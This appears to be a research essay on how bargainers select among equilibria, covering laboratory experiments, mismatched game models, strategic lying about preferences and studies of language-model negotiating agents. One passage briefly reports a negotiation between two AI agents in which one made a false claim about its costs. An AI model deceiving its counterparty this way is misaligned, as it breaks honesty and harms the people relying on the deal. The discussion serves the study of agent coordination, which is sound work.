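The Nash split appears in the table because level 0 is assumed to choose demands uniformly at random. Against such an opponent, a demand's chance of success is proportional to the amount it leaves for the opponent. Player 2 therefore maximizes their own utility multiplied by the number of units left for player 1, which is the Nash product because player 1 is risk-neutral. Player 1 asks for only 50 because they act as if player 2 were risk-neutral too, although player 2 isn't.

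The pattern changes if the players can demand only 40, 50 or 60 units. Against a random opponent, a demand of 40 always succeeds, 50 succeeds two times in three, and 60 one time in three. At level 1, both players demand 40, whether or not they are risk-averse. At level 2, both demand 60. Two level-1 players leave 20 units unclaimed, and two level-2 players get nothing. If a level-1 player meets a level-2 player, the level-2 player gets 60, whichever side they are on. Nobody demands 50, which is the most common demand in the logit equilibrium of the same game.

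If a level-0 player instead demands half because it is the obvious number, every higher level demands half too. So the model's prediction depends heavily on what people imagine an unreflective opponent would do.

### How people respond to bargaining power

Laboratory experiments can test whether people respond to the features of a game that theories of rational bargaining treat as important. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had participants play a demand game and a less structured bargaining game against changing opponents. The players' disagreement payoffs were unequal and varied randomly between plays, and both players knew them.

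With risk-neutral players, the Nash split gives each player their disagreement payoff plus half of what remains. A 10-unit rise in player 1's disagreement payoff should raise player 1's share by 5 units. Participants responded only about half as much as the theory predicted, both to their own disagreement payoff and to their opponent's. This held in both games and in both early and late rounds, and moderate changes in the stakes made little difference.

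Anbarci and Feltovich showed that risk aversion can't explain this result. They also tried quantal response equilibrium, which had "at best, mixed success". A simple model in which people care about the other player's payoff did better. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes won't take full advantage of a strong position, so their demands stay closer to half.

A level-k model can produce the same average response. Let d₁ and d₂ be the two players' disagreement payoffs, and suppose again that level-0 demands are uniform from 0 to 100. At level 1, a risk-neutral player 1 demands 50 + d₁/2, responding fully to d₁ but not to d₂. At level 2, player 1 demands 50 − d₂/2, responding fully to d₂ but not to d₁. If the two levels are equally common, the average demand is 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/4. Under the Nash split, player 1 gets 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2, so the average response to each disagreement payoff is half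 the Nash prediction.

This match is at most weak evidence for the model. The model implies that some people respond only to their own disagreement payoff and others only to their opponent's, but an average can't show whether they do. The model also doesn't explain why people under-respond by a similar amount in the less structured game. Concern for the other player's payoff is a simpler explanation of both results.

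### The pull of equal splits

Other experiments also show that people are drawn to equality, though what they equalize depends on what they know. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, review a series by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which two players divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its owner a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize, and the players' prizes could differ. A larger prize only rescales a player's utilities, so the Nash split of the tickets is always 50:50.

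When each player knew only their own prize, the players usually divided the tickets equally. When both knew both prizes, they often moved towards equal expected earnings. With prizes of $20 and $5, equal expected earnings would require giving 80 tickets to the player with the smaller prize. A later experiment found the same shift even when only the player with the smaller prize knew both amounts. This is a problem for any theory that assumes scale invariance, because the players compared how much money each would get.

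In 1992 Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested whether an irrelevant detail could lead people away from an equal split. Two players each received four cards from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces were worth £10 together and nothing separately. Unless one player held all four, the players had to pool their cards to earn anything, so holding more aces gave neither player more bargaining power. The players then played a demand game over the £10.

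When both players had two aces, 95 per cent of them asked for £5. Among players with one ace, 48 per cent still asked for £5, but 33 per cent asked for £2.50. Among players with three aces, 52 per cent asked for £5, 24 per cent compromised on £6, and only 12 per cent asked for £7.50. Many players with one ace were therefore willing to accept less because of the cards, but few players with three aces were confident enough to demand the full £7.50.

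Their caution was sensible. A demand for £7.50 would succeed only about a third of the time against players with one ace and earn about £2.50 on average. A demand for £5 would succeed at least 81 per cent of the time and earn at least £4.05.

A logit equilibrium can reproduce this kind of caution, but not the concentration of demands on a single number. At μ = 10 for a total of 100 units, the middle 80 per cent of predicted demands range from 26.4 to 57.3, whereas nearly everyone with two aces asked for exactly half. A level-k model with risk-neutral players and uniform level-0 demands predicts that everyone will ask for half, but it predicts the same when one player has three aces. To explain the effect of the cards, we would have to assume that level-0 players demand a share that matches their aces.

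### Focal points when interests conflict

Schelling argued that people can coordinate on a solution that stands out, even if it favours one side. He called such a solution a focal point. An equal split stands out, but people may also choose it because they think it is fair. Experimenters therefore prefer to test focal points with labels, because few people care whether an option is called X or Y.

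Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked pairs of players to choose between options labelled X and Y, and paid them only if they both chose the same one. When each option paid $5 to both players, 76 per cent chose X, which gives two randomly chosen players a 64 per cent chance of matching. In the other versions, one player got more from X and the other more from Y.

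| Payoffs if the players match | Chose X | Chance of matching | Chance of matching if both randomize as in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% | 50% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% | 50% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% | 50% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% | 44% |

A difference of ten cents was enough to make players match less often than if they had tossed coins. The figures imply that only about a quarter of the players who would gain from X chose it, compared with about three-quarters of their opponents, so most people on both sides chose the option that favoured the other player. With larger differences, most people on both sides chose the option that paid them more.

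A level-k model can explain this reversal. Suppose level-0 players choose their own favourite split 52 per cent of the time. If a level-1 player would get $5.10 from their favourite split and $5 from the other, they expect $2.45 from insisting and $2.60 from giving way, so they give way. If their favourite split pays $6 instead, they expect $2.88 from insisting and still $2.60 from giving way, so they insist. If most people are at level 1, both sides give way in the first case and insist in the second.

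Logit equilibrium can't produce the result for $5.10. If both sides behave alike, they choose their favourite between 50 and 50.5 per cent of the time at every level of noise, so they match half the time. But the level-k explanation works only if level-0 players choose their favourite between 50.5 and 54.5 per cent of the time.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) repeated the experiment with different stakes. Larger stakes made players choose the prominent label more often when their interests coincided, but had no effect on how often they matched when their interests conflicted. These matching rates were close to the predictions of both the level-k model and the randomized equilibrium, so they aren't evidence for one model over the other.

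### Claims on a table

Labels work better when the game looks like bargaining. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) showed players a grid with valuable discs on it and a base for each player. The players claimed discs at the same time, and both got nothing if they claimed the same disc. The positions of the discs did not affect the payoffs, but players could coordinate by each taking the discs closer to their own base.

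When the two discs were worth 6 and 5, more than three-quarters of players claimed the closer one. On average, pairs earned 65 per cent of the available money, compared with 49 per cent when the discs' positions gave no clue. The advantage shrank as the discs became more unequal. Pairs earned 51 per cent with the clue and 46 per cent without it when the discs were worth 8 and 3, and 37 and 35 per cent when they were worth 10 and 1. When the players' interests didn't conflict, the same clue raised earnings from 47 to 84 per cent.

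Unequal payoffs alone don't seem to cause most of the coordination failure. The review by Isoni and colleagues describes a "pizza night" game in which the same player gets more wherever the two meet, so the players have no reason to disagree about where to go. Players coordinated better in this game than in the battle of the sexes, even when one got 17 and the other 4.

In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), players let their own payoffs influence their choices even when they didn't know the other player's payoffs, although this couldn't help them coordinate.

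Schelling expected focal points to matter in open negotiation too, because talks with a deadline have a last moment when neither side can respond to the other. In a 2014 version of the disc game, players could see and revise each other's claims for 90 seconds. They rarely left anything unclaimed, and they then tried to make the division as equal as possible. The positions of the discs mattered mainly when several divisions did this equally well, in which case they influenced who got the larger share.

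### What the models need from the data

Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, changed the rules so that players lost only the discs that both had claimed. Claiming every disc is then never worse than claiming fewer. Level-k and similar models therefore predict that players will claim everything, whatever they expect the other to do, and if both do, they get nothing.

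In 24 games with 100 participants, between 35 and 63 per cent claimed everything, and more than half did so in only four games. Most of the others claimed one of the shares in the most equal efficient division, and they were more likely to claim discs near their own base. This fits a theory called team reasoning, in which people ask what the pair should do and then do their part. But in every game at least a third of participants claimed everything, so neither theory describes everyone.

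Predicting a particular negotiation requires different estimates for each model. Quantal response equilibrium needs an error parameter for each side and utility functions that include any concern for fairness. It also needs the right list of options, because listing the same demand twice gives that demand twice the weight in the formula. With these inputs, the model plausibly explains why people make cautious demands and how often they leave money unclaimed.

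A level-k model requires the proportion of people at each level and an assumption about level 0. It is better at explaining why both sides give way or both insist, because it allows their expectations to be wrong. But a modeller who can choose level 0 after seeing the demands can make the model fit almost any split. The model predicts the split only if the modeller fixes level 0 in advance, for example by estimating it from one set of games and applying it to another.

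## How the answer depends on each agent's model of the game

Two bargainers can follow the same selection rule and still choose different divisions, because they may apply it to different models of the game. *Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between the result a player expects under their own model and the result they get. It studies network games, in which each player's best action depends on the others' actions and on an outside shock, such as a change in demand. These games have only one equilibrium, so there is nothing to select, but tiny differences between the players' models can still cause arbitrarily large losses. Suppose two players should each choose 0.99 times the other's action plus the shock. If one thinks the shock is 1 and the other thinks it is 1.01, they choose 100 and 101, so a difference of 0.01 in their estimates becomes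 a difference of 1 in their actions.

In bargaining, the players can't lose more than their gains from agreement, but a tiny difference between their models can make them lose all of those gains. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) describes a formal model in which each player has their own version of the game, with its own players, actions and preferences. A hypergame Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that is an equilibrium in every player's version. Bargainers with different models usually have many of these. In the demand game, an efficient split qualifies if it gives each player more than either of them thinks that player would get from disagreement. Bargaining fails because the selection rule picks a different split in each version.

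### Counting strategies and players

In Harsanyi and Selten's theory, agents make every possible mistake with the same small probability, so listing an action twice makes an agent twice as likely to take it by mistake.

Van Damme shows that listing the same plan twice can change the solution. Player 1 can take 2 units and leave player 2 with nothing, or enter a game in which each player chooses left or right. In that game, player 1 gets 1 if the choices match, and player 2 gets 1 if they differ. Player 1 should never enter, so player 2's choice matters only if player 1 enters by mistake. If player 1's list of plans contains "enter and choose left" twice and "enter and choose right" once, a mistaken entry is more likely to lead to left, so under the theory player 2 should choose right. If the list repeats the other plan instead, player 2 should choose left. The theory merges duplicate actions,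 but only after adding the mistakes.

Here the duplication affects only what player 2 would do after a mistake, but treating one player as several agents can also change the outcome. In the battle of the sexes from earlier, the players divide four units 3:1 or 1:3, and player 1 can take an outside option worth 2 instead of entering. Harsanyi and Selten treat player 1's two decisions as those of separate agents and solve the battle of the sexes in isolation, so player 1 takes the outside option.

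Now suppose we write the game as a single table, in which player 1 is one agent with three plans: take the option, enter and choose A, or enter and choose B. The same theory then gives a different answer:

1. Entering and choosing B gives player 1 at most 1, so the theory deletes this plan.
2. Two strict equilibria remain. In one, player 1 takes the option and player 2 chooses B, because mistaken entries are equally likely to lead to A and B, and player 2 gains more from matching B. In the other, player 1 enters and both choose A.
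3. The second equilibrium pays 3 and 1 instead of 2 and 0, so payoff dominance selects it.

If player 1 uses the table and player 2 uses the version with separate agents, player 1 enters and chooses A, but player 2 chooses B three-quarters of the time. Player 1 gets 0.75 on average instead of the 2 it could have had for certain.

The number of negotiators matters too. Suppose player 2 in the running example sends two delegates to a unanimity game. Both have player 2's utility function, and both must name the same division as player 1. The theory maximizes the product of everyone's gains, which now includes player 2's gain twice. The product becomes x × (100 − x), and player 1's share falls from 66.7 to 50. If player 1 regards the delegates as a single player, player 1 will still name 66.7:33.3, and the talks will fail.

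*Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) takes the opposite approach to Harsanyi and Selten's. Its axioms require that adding irrelevant strategies or players not change the solutions, and that the solutions respect backward induction. Like Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements, these axioms allow both divisions in the battle of the sexes.

### Different estimates of the disagreement payoffs

Suppose two risk-neutral players divide one unit and would get d₁ and d₂ if they failed to agree. Writing g for d₁ − d₂, Nash's rule gives:

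player 1's share = d₁ + (1 − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (1 + g)/2

If player 1 estimates the gap as g₁ and player 2 estimates it as g₂, player 1 demands (1 + g₁)/2 and player 2 demands 1 − (1 + g₂)/2. The demands add up to 1 + (g₁ − g₂)/2, so bargaining breaks down whenever g₁ is greater than g₂.

For example, suppose both disagreement payoffs are 0.3, and each player knows their own but thinks the other's is 0.1. Player 1 then estimates the gap as 0.2 and player 2 estimates it as −0.2. Each demands 0.6, for a total of 1.2, so each gets 0.3 instead of 0.5. If each instead thought the other's disagreement payoff was 0.5, both would demand 0.4 and leave 0.2 unclaimed.

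Errors about disagreement payoffs can cancel out. If both players think player 1's disagreement payoff is 0.2 higher than player 2's when the two are equal, they agree on a 60:40 split. Player 2 gets less than an even split, but no surplus is wasted. A player who overestimates both disagreement payoffs by the same amount also makes the right demand, because the demand depends only on the gap between them.

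If the players' errors are independent and follow the same distribution, g₁ is greater than g₂ about half the time, however small the errors are. Better information that halves the errors also halves the typical excess, but the players fail to agree just as often.

Small errors are less serious when the players can revise their demands. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) describes LLM-based driving agents whose claims first added up to 1.05. The agents made small concessions that brought the total down to 1.00, and they agreed. In another run, the agents kept confronting each other, their demands moved further apart, and the talks broke down.

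### Risk attitudes, priors and available options

In the running example, suppose player 1 thinks player 2's utility is the square root of the units they receive, while player 2 sees themselves as risk-neutral. If each correctly applies Nash's rule to the game they think they are playing, player 1 demands 66.7 and player 2 demands 50, so both get nothing.

Player 1 may not be able to infer player 2's attitude to risk from past negotiations. If player 2 has usually settled for a third of the total, they may be risk-averse, or they may be risk-neutral and twice as impatient as their opponents. In a one-shot demand game, where patience is irrelevant, the first explanation implies a demand of 33.3 and the second a demand of 50.

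Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* gives an example of this problem in which more data never helps. One player offers the other a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose a responder has always refused offers below 20 per cent. Resentment of unfair offers might account for 15 points of this threshold and hope of better future offers for 5, or the reverse. Both explanations fit the record equally well. But in a game both players know is their last, the responder would accept anything above 15 per cent in the first case and anything above 5 per cent in the second. A proposer who is 90 per cent sure of the second explanation does best to offer just over 5 per cent, though the responder will refuse this and leave both with nothing if the first explanation is true. The offer earns the proposer about 85.5 per cent of the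 money on average, compared with about 85 per cent for the safe offer of just over 15 per cent.

Differences in priors can have equally abrupt effects. In the earlier example where player 1 is either strong or weak, Harsanyi and Selten's theory favours 50:50 over 80:20 if the probability that player 1 is strong is below about 25.7 per cent. If player 2 puts this probability at 25 per cent and a weak player 1 assumes that both put it at 26 per cent, player 2 names 50:50 and player 1 names 80:20. If the players use noise to select an equilibrium, they also need to agree on what kind of noise affects the game. If they use a level-k model, they need to agree on what a level-0 player would do.

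One player may also overlook an option or a restriction. Suppose only player 2 knows about the law from the earlier example, which forbids player 1 to take more than 66.7 units. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, player 1 demands 61.8 and player 2 demands 52, so bargaining breaks down. Under Nash's rule, the law makes no difference and the players still agree. This is a practical argument for independence of irrelevant alternatives, separate from any argument about fairness. The argument is limited, because a law that capped player 1's share at 60 would cause a mismatch under Nash's rule too.

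### Honest errors and deliberate lies

Honest errors make demands too low as often as too high, but a player who lies does so to get more. Suppose the players report their disagreement payoffs to a neutral program that applies Nash's rule. A player who overstates their own payoff by 0.1 raises their share by 0.05, but if both overstate by the same amount, the split doesn't change.

But either player can keep gaining by raising their report until the two reports add up to 1, when the program gives each player exactly what they reported. If the reports add up to more than 1, the program finds no possible agreement. Any pair of reports that adds up to exactly 1 is therefore an equilibrium, provided that neither player has understated their payoff, just as any pair of demands that adds up to 1 is an equilibrium in the demand game.

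Players can also lie about their utility functions. In the running example, player 2 can raise their share from 33.3 to 50 by claiming to be risk-neutral. If the program believed any claim, player 2 could say that fewer than 99 units would be worthless to them, and get 99. *Lying in negotiations* generalizes this to every rule that depends only on the disagreement point and the players' utilities. A player who knows the other's utility function can work out what outcome the rule would give for each set of preferences they could claim, then claim the preferences that lead to the outcome they like best.

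When both players lie about their preferences, the result can be reasonable. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied players who divide several goods and can report any increasing utility function that isn't risk-seeking. Under a class of rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, an equilibrium can give the players the division they would get by trading at market prices with equal incomes. With a single good, this is an equal split. The players then agree, but the differences in risk attitude that the rule was supposed to reflect no longer affect the division.

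People may lie in bargaining even when they have no incentive to. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, Parco and Murphy (2012) ran an experiment in which a large enough bonus for settling made honesty the best strategy whatever the other player did, but participants kept misreporting. AI agents can also mislead each other. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reproduces a negotiation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller that included a false claim about costs.

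### Asking for less as insurance

Agents who know that their models may differ can shade their demands, asking for slightly less than the rule recommends. Suppose player 1's disagreement payoff is 0.3 and they lower their demand from 0.6 to 0.5. They lose 0.1 if a demand of 0.6 would have succeeded, and gain 0.2 if the lower demand prevents a breakdown. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the same trade-off between a better deal and the risk of refusal. It adds that more capable AI may not remove the resulting failures, because they come from the agents' incentives.

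To see what players lose and gain by shading their demands, suppose the demands their models imply are equally likely to total anything from 0.8 to 1.2, and that neither player tends to ask for more than the other. If their models always matched, each would get 0.5 on average.

| Each player lowers their demand by | Chance of agreement | Average payoff if disagreement pays 0 | Average payoff if disagreement pays 0.3 |
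|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.225 | 0.375 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 0.319 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Shading by 0.1 prevents every breakdown but leaves an average of 0.2 unclaimed. This is well worth doing if the disagreement payoff is zero, but if it is 0.3, each player gains only 0.025 overall.

Each player would also prefer the other to do the shading. If the disagreement payoff is 0.3 and only player 1 shades by 0.05, player 1's average payoff falls from 0.375 to 0.370, while player 2's rises to 0.402. Neither player therefore has a reason to shade alone, although both would be better off if both shaded. The players need to agree on how much to shade as well as on the rule.

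### Agreeing on a model first

*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes that agents agree on a common model of the game before choosing how to play it. The paper's example is a game of Chicken, in which each agent wants the other to back down and the worst outcome is that neither does. Each agent observes the payoffs with some error and, by default, plays the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in its own version. In a quarter of games, neither backs down. Under Clifton's scheme, the agents instead report their versions, average them, and play the best equilibrium of the combined game.

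If the players applied the scheme to the disagreement payoffs, they would average their estimates of 0.2 and −0.2 to get a gap of zero, and each would get 0.5. But player 1 could report 0.4 instead, which would raise the average to 0.1 and player 1's share to 0.55. Clifton's agents deter this by refusing to combine reports that are too far apart. A limit of 0.5 would block the false report, which differs from player 2's by 0.6. A smaller lie would still succeed, and honest estimates may also differ by more than the limit. A stricter limit deters more lies but rejects more honest reports, so in equilibrium the agents sometimes fail to agree on a model.

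Clifton lists other difficulties. If an agent's decisions come from a neural network, someone must first extract from it a model that the agent can report. The agreed model may have an equilibrium that involves conflict, or may contain a mistake that both sides share. For example, two states that underestimate the risk of false alarms might both put their nuclear weapons on sensitive triggers. The developers must also choose compatible methods for combining reports and solving the combined game, and this choice has several equilibria of its own.

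Agents that share a model of the game may still bargain aggressively. In *Who Should Know What?*, language models from different developers made a final offer in 70 of 90 negotiations with full information, and raised their demands in 53 of those offers. With coarser information, they made a final offer in 49 of 90 negotiations and raised their demands in only 19.

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested whether sharing information helps two language models avoid incompatible demands. The models exchanged messages and then bought resources from a common pool for their own projects. If their combined purchases of any resource exceeded the supply, both earned nothing. Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini exceeded the supply in 12.3 per cent of rounds when each saw only its own projects, and in 8.1 per cent when both could see all the projects from the start.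 But they abandoned agreements almost as often with the shared information, in 13.8 per cent of rounds compared with 14.8, according to an AI judge. Each model could find the best joint plan when working alone with full information, so their failures were not simply due to a lack of reasoning ability, though stronger models may do better.

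## Whether AI agents designed separately could select the same equilibrium

Suppose one company builds a purchasing agent and another builds a sales agent, and neither sees the other's work. If both agents used the same selection theory, they could in principle make compatible demands without communicating. Whether this would work depends on the theory, how the developers design and train the agents, and what the agents can tell each other.

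### Four premises

The argument that a selection theory could coordinate such agents has four premises:

1. The theory gives exactly one answer for the game.
2. Each agent uses the theory.
3. Each agent applies it to the same model of the game.
4. Each agent expects the other to meet these conditions too.

If all four are true in the running example and the theory selects the Nash split, the agents demand 66.7 and 33.3 and reach agreement.

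Theory alone can establish only the first premise. Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects one solution for every game, though it cannot satisfy the consistency condition that Norde and colleagues studied. Even a unique solution doesn't guarantee that agents will coordinate. In the battle of the sexes, the theory selects a randomized equilibrium, so two agents who follow it will often choose different actions. In large games, the agents may also have to approximate the solution, and their approximations may differ.

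The second premise depends on the developers. The risk-averse player gets 33.3 units under Nash's rule and 50 under an equal split, so a developer who expects to represent that player would prefer the equal split. Choosing a theory is then a bargaining problem with the same conflict of interest as the original one. The conflict is milder if each developer's agents take both sides equally often, because the agents then average 50 units under either rule and the developers mainly need everyone to use the same one. An industry standard could settle this, but Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that the main protocols for connecting AI agents, MCP and A2A, specify how messages travel and do nothing to ensure that a negotiation ends well.

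A developer may also gain by changing what the agent wants. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. Sending a negotiator who is less eager to settle has long been an advantage, and an AI agent's preferences are much easier to choose than a human's. They warn of a "race to the bottom" that destroys the gains from agreement. For example, if two agents are dividing 100 units, and one regards anything below 70 as worthless and the other anything below 40, no agreement suits both, whatever theory of equilibrium selection they use.

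Agents may also depart from a theory even when the best strategy is clear. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two language models in an auction where bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the second did so in only one, although the rest of its bids were close.

The third premise holds only if the agents communicate or share a source of information, because an agent cannot work out from theory alone what the other side would get from disagreement or how much it dislikes risk. Small differences between the agents' models can make their demands incompatible.

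The fourth premise matters because an agent that is unsure what the other will do may do better to ignore the theory. If each agent in the demand game will demand either its Nash share or half, player 1 should demand its Nash share of 66.7 only when it is at least 75 per cent sure that player 2 will demand 33.3.

Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that player 2 uses Nash's rule, a 90 per cent chance that, if so, player 2 has the right model of the game, and a 90 per cent chance that, if both are true, player 2 expects the same of player 1. The chance that all three are true is then about 73 per cent, so player 1 asks for 50 instead. If player 2 demands 33.3, the agents leave 16.7 units unclaimed, although both know the theory and understand the game.

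Agents can form the right expectations about each other without being copies. Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. Evidence that another developer's agent reasons in the same way might therefore affect an agent's choices much as facing a copy would, at least in games where cooperation benefits both sides.

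### Coordinating without shared labels

Computer scientists have studied an easier version of the problem, in which the agents want the same outcome. In zero-shot coordination, separately trained agents must work together the first time they meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) assumes that the developers can agree on a learning algorithm but share no labels for the actions, so the agents can't use a convention such as "choose the first option".

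In one example, two agents each pull one of ten levers. Each agent receives 1 if both choose the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if both choose the tenth, and nothing if they choose different levers. Agents are usually trained by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Each developer's agents then settle on one of the first nine levers, but agents from different developers will probably have settled on different ones. If all nine are equally likely, the agents match one time in nine and receive 0.11 on average.

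Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, randomly swaps equivalent actions during training. A plan to pull one of the nine better levers then earns only 0.11 on average, because the swap may lead the partner to pull any of the nine. The tenth lever has no equivalent, so a plan to pull it always earns 0.9, and agents trained by other-play choose it. Pulling the tenth lever is a good choice only if the partner was trained the same way. An agent trained to do well with self-play agents would never pull it.

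*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) relates this work to Harsanyi and Selten's theory, which also requires that the solution not depend on labels. It also shows that other-play can have more than one best answer. Suppose there are two levers and two rounds, and in each round the agents gain 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't. They can only guess in the first round, after which each sees what the other chose. If they matched, they can match again in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching.

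Both plans are optimal under other-play, and the agents earn 0.5 on average if they follow the same one. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they fail to match in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and they lose 0.5 on average. If each developer is equally likely to end up with either plan, the agents earn nothing on average.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play becomes optimal if the developers add a common tie-break. In their version, each developer trains several agents, uses a neural network with random weights to assign a number to each possible course of play, and keeps the agent with the highest average number. In experiments with up to 32 candidates, separately trained agents scored close to the maximum, whereas ordinary other-play produced incompatible agents.

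But the tie-break works only if every developer uses the same random weights, which is the kind of arbitrary arrangement that zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose letting developers share general ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. For example, "repeat what worked" might count as a general idea, and it would settle the game with two levers.

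No developer cares whether agents repeat or switch, as long as they all do the same, but a common tie-break is harder to agree on in bargaining. In the battle of the sexes, where the players divide four units 3:1 or 1:3, any tie-break that avoids randomizing gives one side three times as much as the other.

### Limiting the cost of a mismatch

Agents that can't agree on an equilibrium may still be able to reduce the harm from failing to agree. In 2022 Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the players will act that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would go to war over a territory. They could avoid the destruction by holding a lottery in which each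 has the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how to do this in a version of Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing, but would never choose to because swerving is always better. Before the game, the players sign a binding agreement to each write "dare" or "swerve" and then act according to what both have written. If only player 1 writes "dare", for example, player 2 concedes and player 1 pays player 2 three units. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them actually dare with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise.

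| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff equals half the old one plus 2.5. This change of scale doesn't affect anyone's best response, so the players should write down whatever they would have done in the original game. Each does at least as well as before, even if both were certain that the other would swerve.

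Sauerberg and Oesterheld's conditions imply that this method can't help in the demand game. Under an efficient split, neither player can gain unless the other loses, so the agreement has to leave the payoffs from every efficient split unchanged. But a change of scale that leaves two different payoffs unchanged, such as 50 and 60, leaves all payoffs unchanged, including the zero each player gets if bargaining breaks down. Payments between the players don't help either if both are risk-neutral.

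Two risk-neutral players could recover their expected losses by selling them to an outside investor. They would commit to claiming all 100 units, paying themselves whatever the demand game would have given them, and giving the investor the rest. If the investor expects to receive 25 units on average and pays 25 in advance, each player gains 12.5 units whatever happens. The players must not be able to commit to particular demands before the sale, since they could then raise the price by promising to make incompatible demands. They also shouldn't learn the price until after they have played, because it might change what they expect of each other.

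DiGiovanni and colleagues take another approach, for computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default strategy. If the defaults would lead to an inefficient outcome, each program lists the improvements it would accept. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome on both. A program can adjust its list to the other's code, so it can accept a modest improvement with a program that concedes little without giving up a better deal with one that concedes more.

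DiGiovanni and colleagues' main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, players always find it at least as good to use programs that guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that player could get from any efficient outcome. Adding this fallback doesn't make a player worse off, because it doesn't reward the opponent for holding out. The theorem requires players to be certain that opponents won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and to prefer the more accommodating of equally good programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that nothing better is guaranteed, since the players can still disagree about any further improvement.

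The value of this guarantee depends on which agreements are possible. If the players can choose any split of the 100 units, an efficient split can leave either player with nothing, so the guarantee is worthless. If only the equal split and the Nash split are available, player 1 is guaranteed 50 units and player 2 is guaranteed 33.3. If player 1 then demands 66.7 and player 2 demands 50, they lose 16.7 units in total instead of 100.

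This protection may also make clashes more common. If both players know about the fallback, player 1 gets at least 50 after demanding 66.7, and player 2 gets at least 33.3 after demanding 50. Neither can lose by making the larger demand, so they may both make it every time. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it takes each player's beliefs about the other's program as given. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's method avoids the problem by leaving the players' incentives unchanged, but it works only in games with room for improvement.

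In many games, several safe improvements are possible and the players have to choose one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common but tended to make agreeing on one harder.

### What language models demand

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games, including the demand game with 100 tokens to divide. The equal split, the Nash split and the Kalai–Smorodinsky split are all 50:50 in this game, so it is an easy test of whether agents using different rules would agree.

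Sixteen of the models played against each other. They were mostly cheaper ones:

- Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without extended reasoning
- OpenAI: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano, and GPT-5 Mini and Nano
- Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without extended reasoning
- Others: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Llama 3.3 70B, Ministral 14B and Qwen 3.5 Flash

Their average demands mostly fell between 32 and 51 per cent of the total. Two models that both demanded 32 would leave 36 tokens unclaimed, while two that both demanded 51 would get nothing. Affonso reports average demands, which don't show how often demands clashed or left tokens unclaimed. A model that averages 41 may always demand 41, or may demand 32 half the time and 50 the other half. The low demands suggest that unclaimed tokens were a bigger problem than clashing demands, but this is a guess.

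Nine stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against fixed strategies, so their results don't show how they would do against each other. In the demand game, Anthropic's models demanded between 32 and 41 per cent, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more.

All 25 models had similar scores in coordination games, between 0.62 and 0.85, but this doesn't mean they would coordinate with each other. Two models can both match their own copies three-quarters of the time while preferring different options. The category also includes matching pennies, in which one player wants the choices to differ. Most games lasted ten rounds with the full history visible, so players could match by adapting to each other without selecting the same equilibrium in advance.

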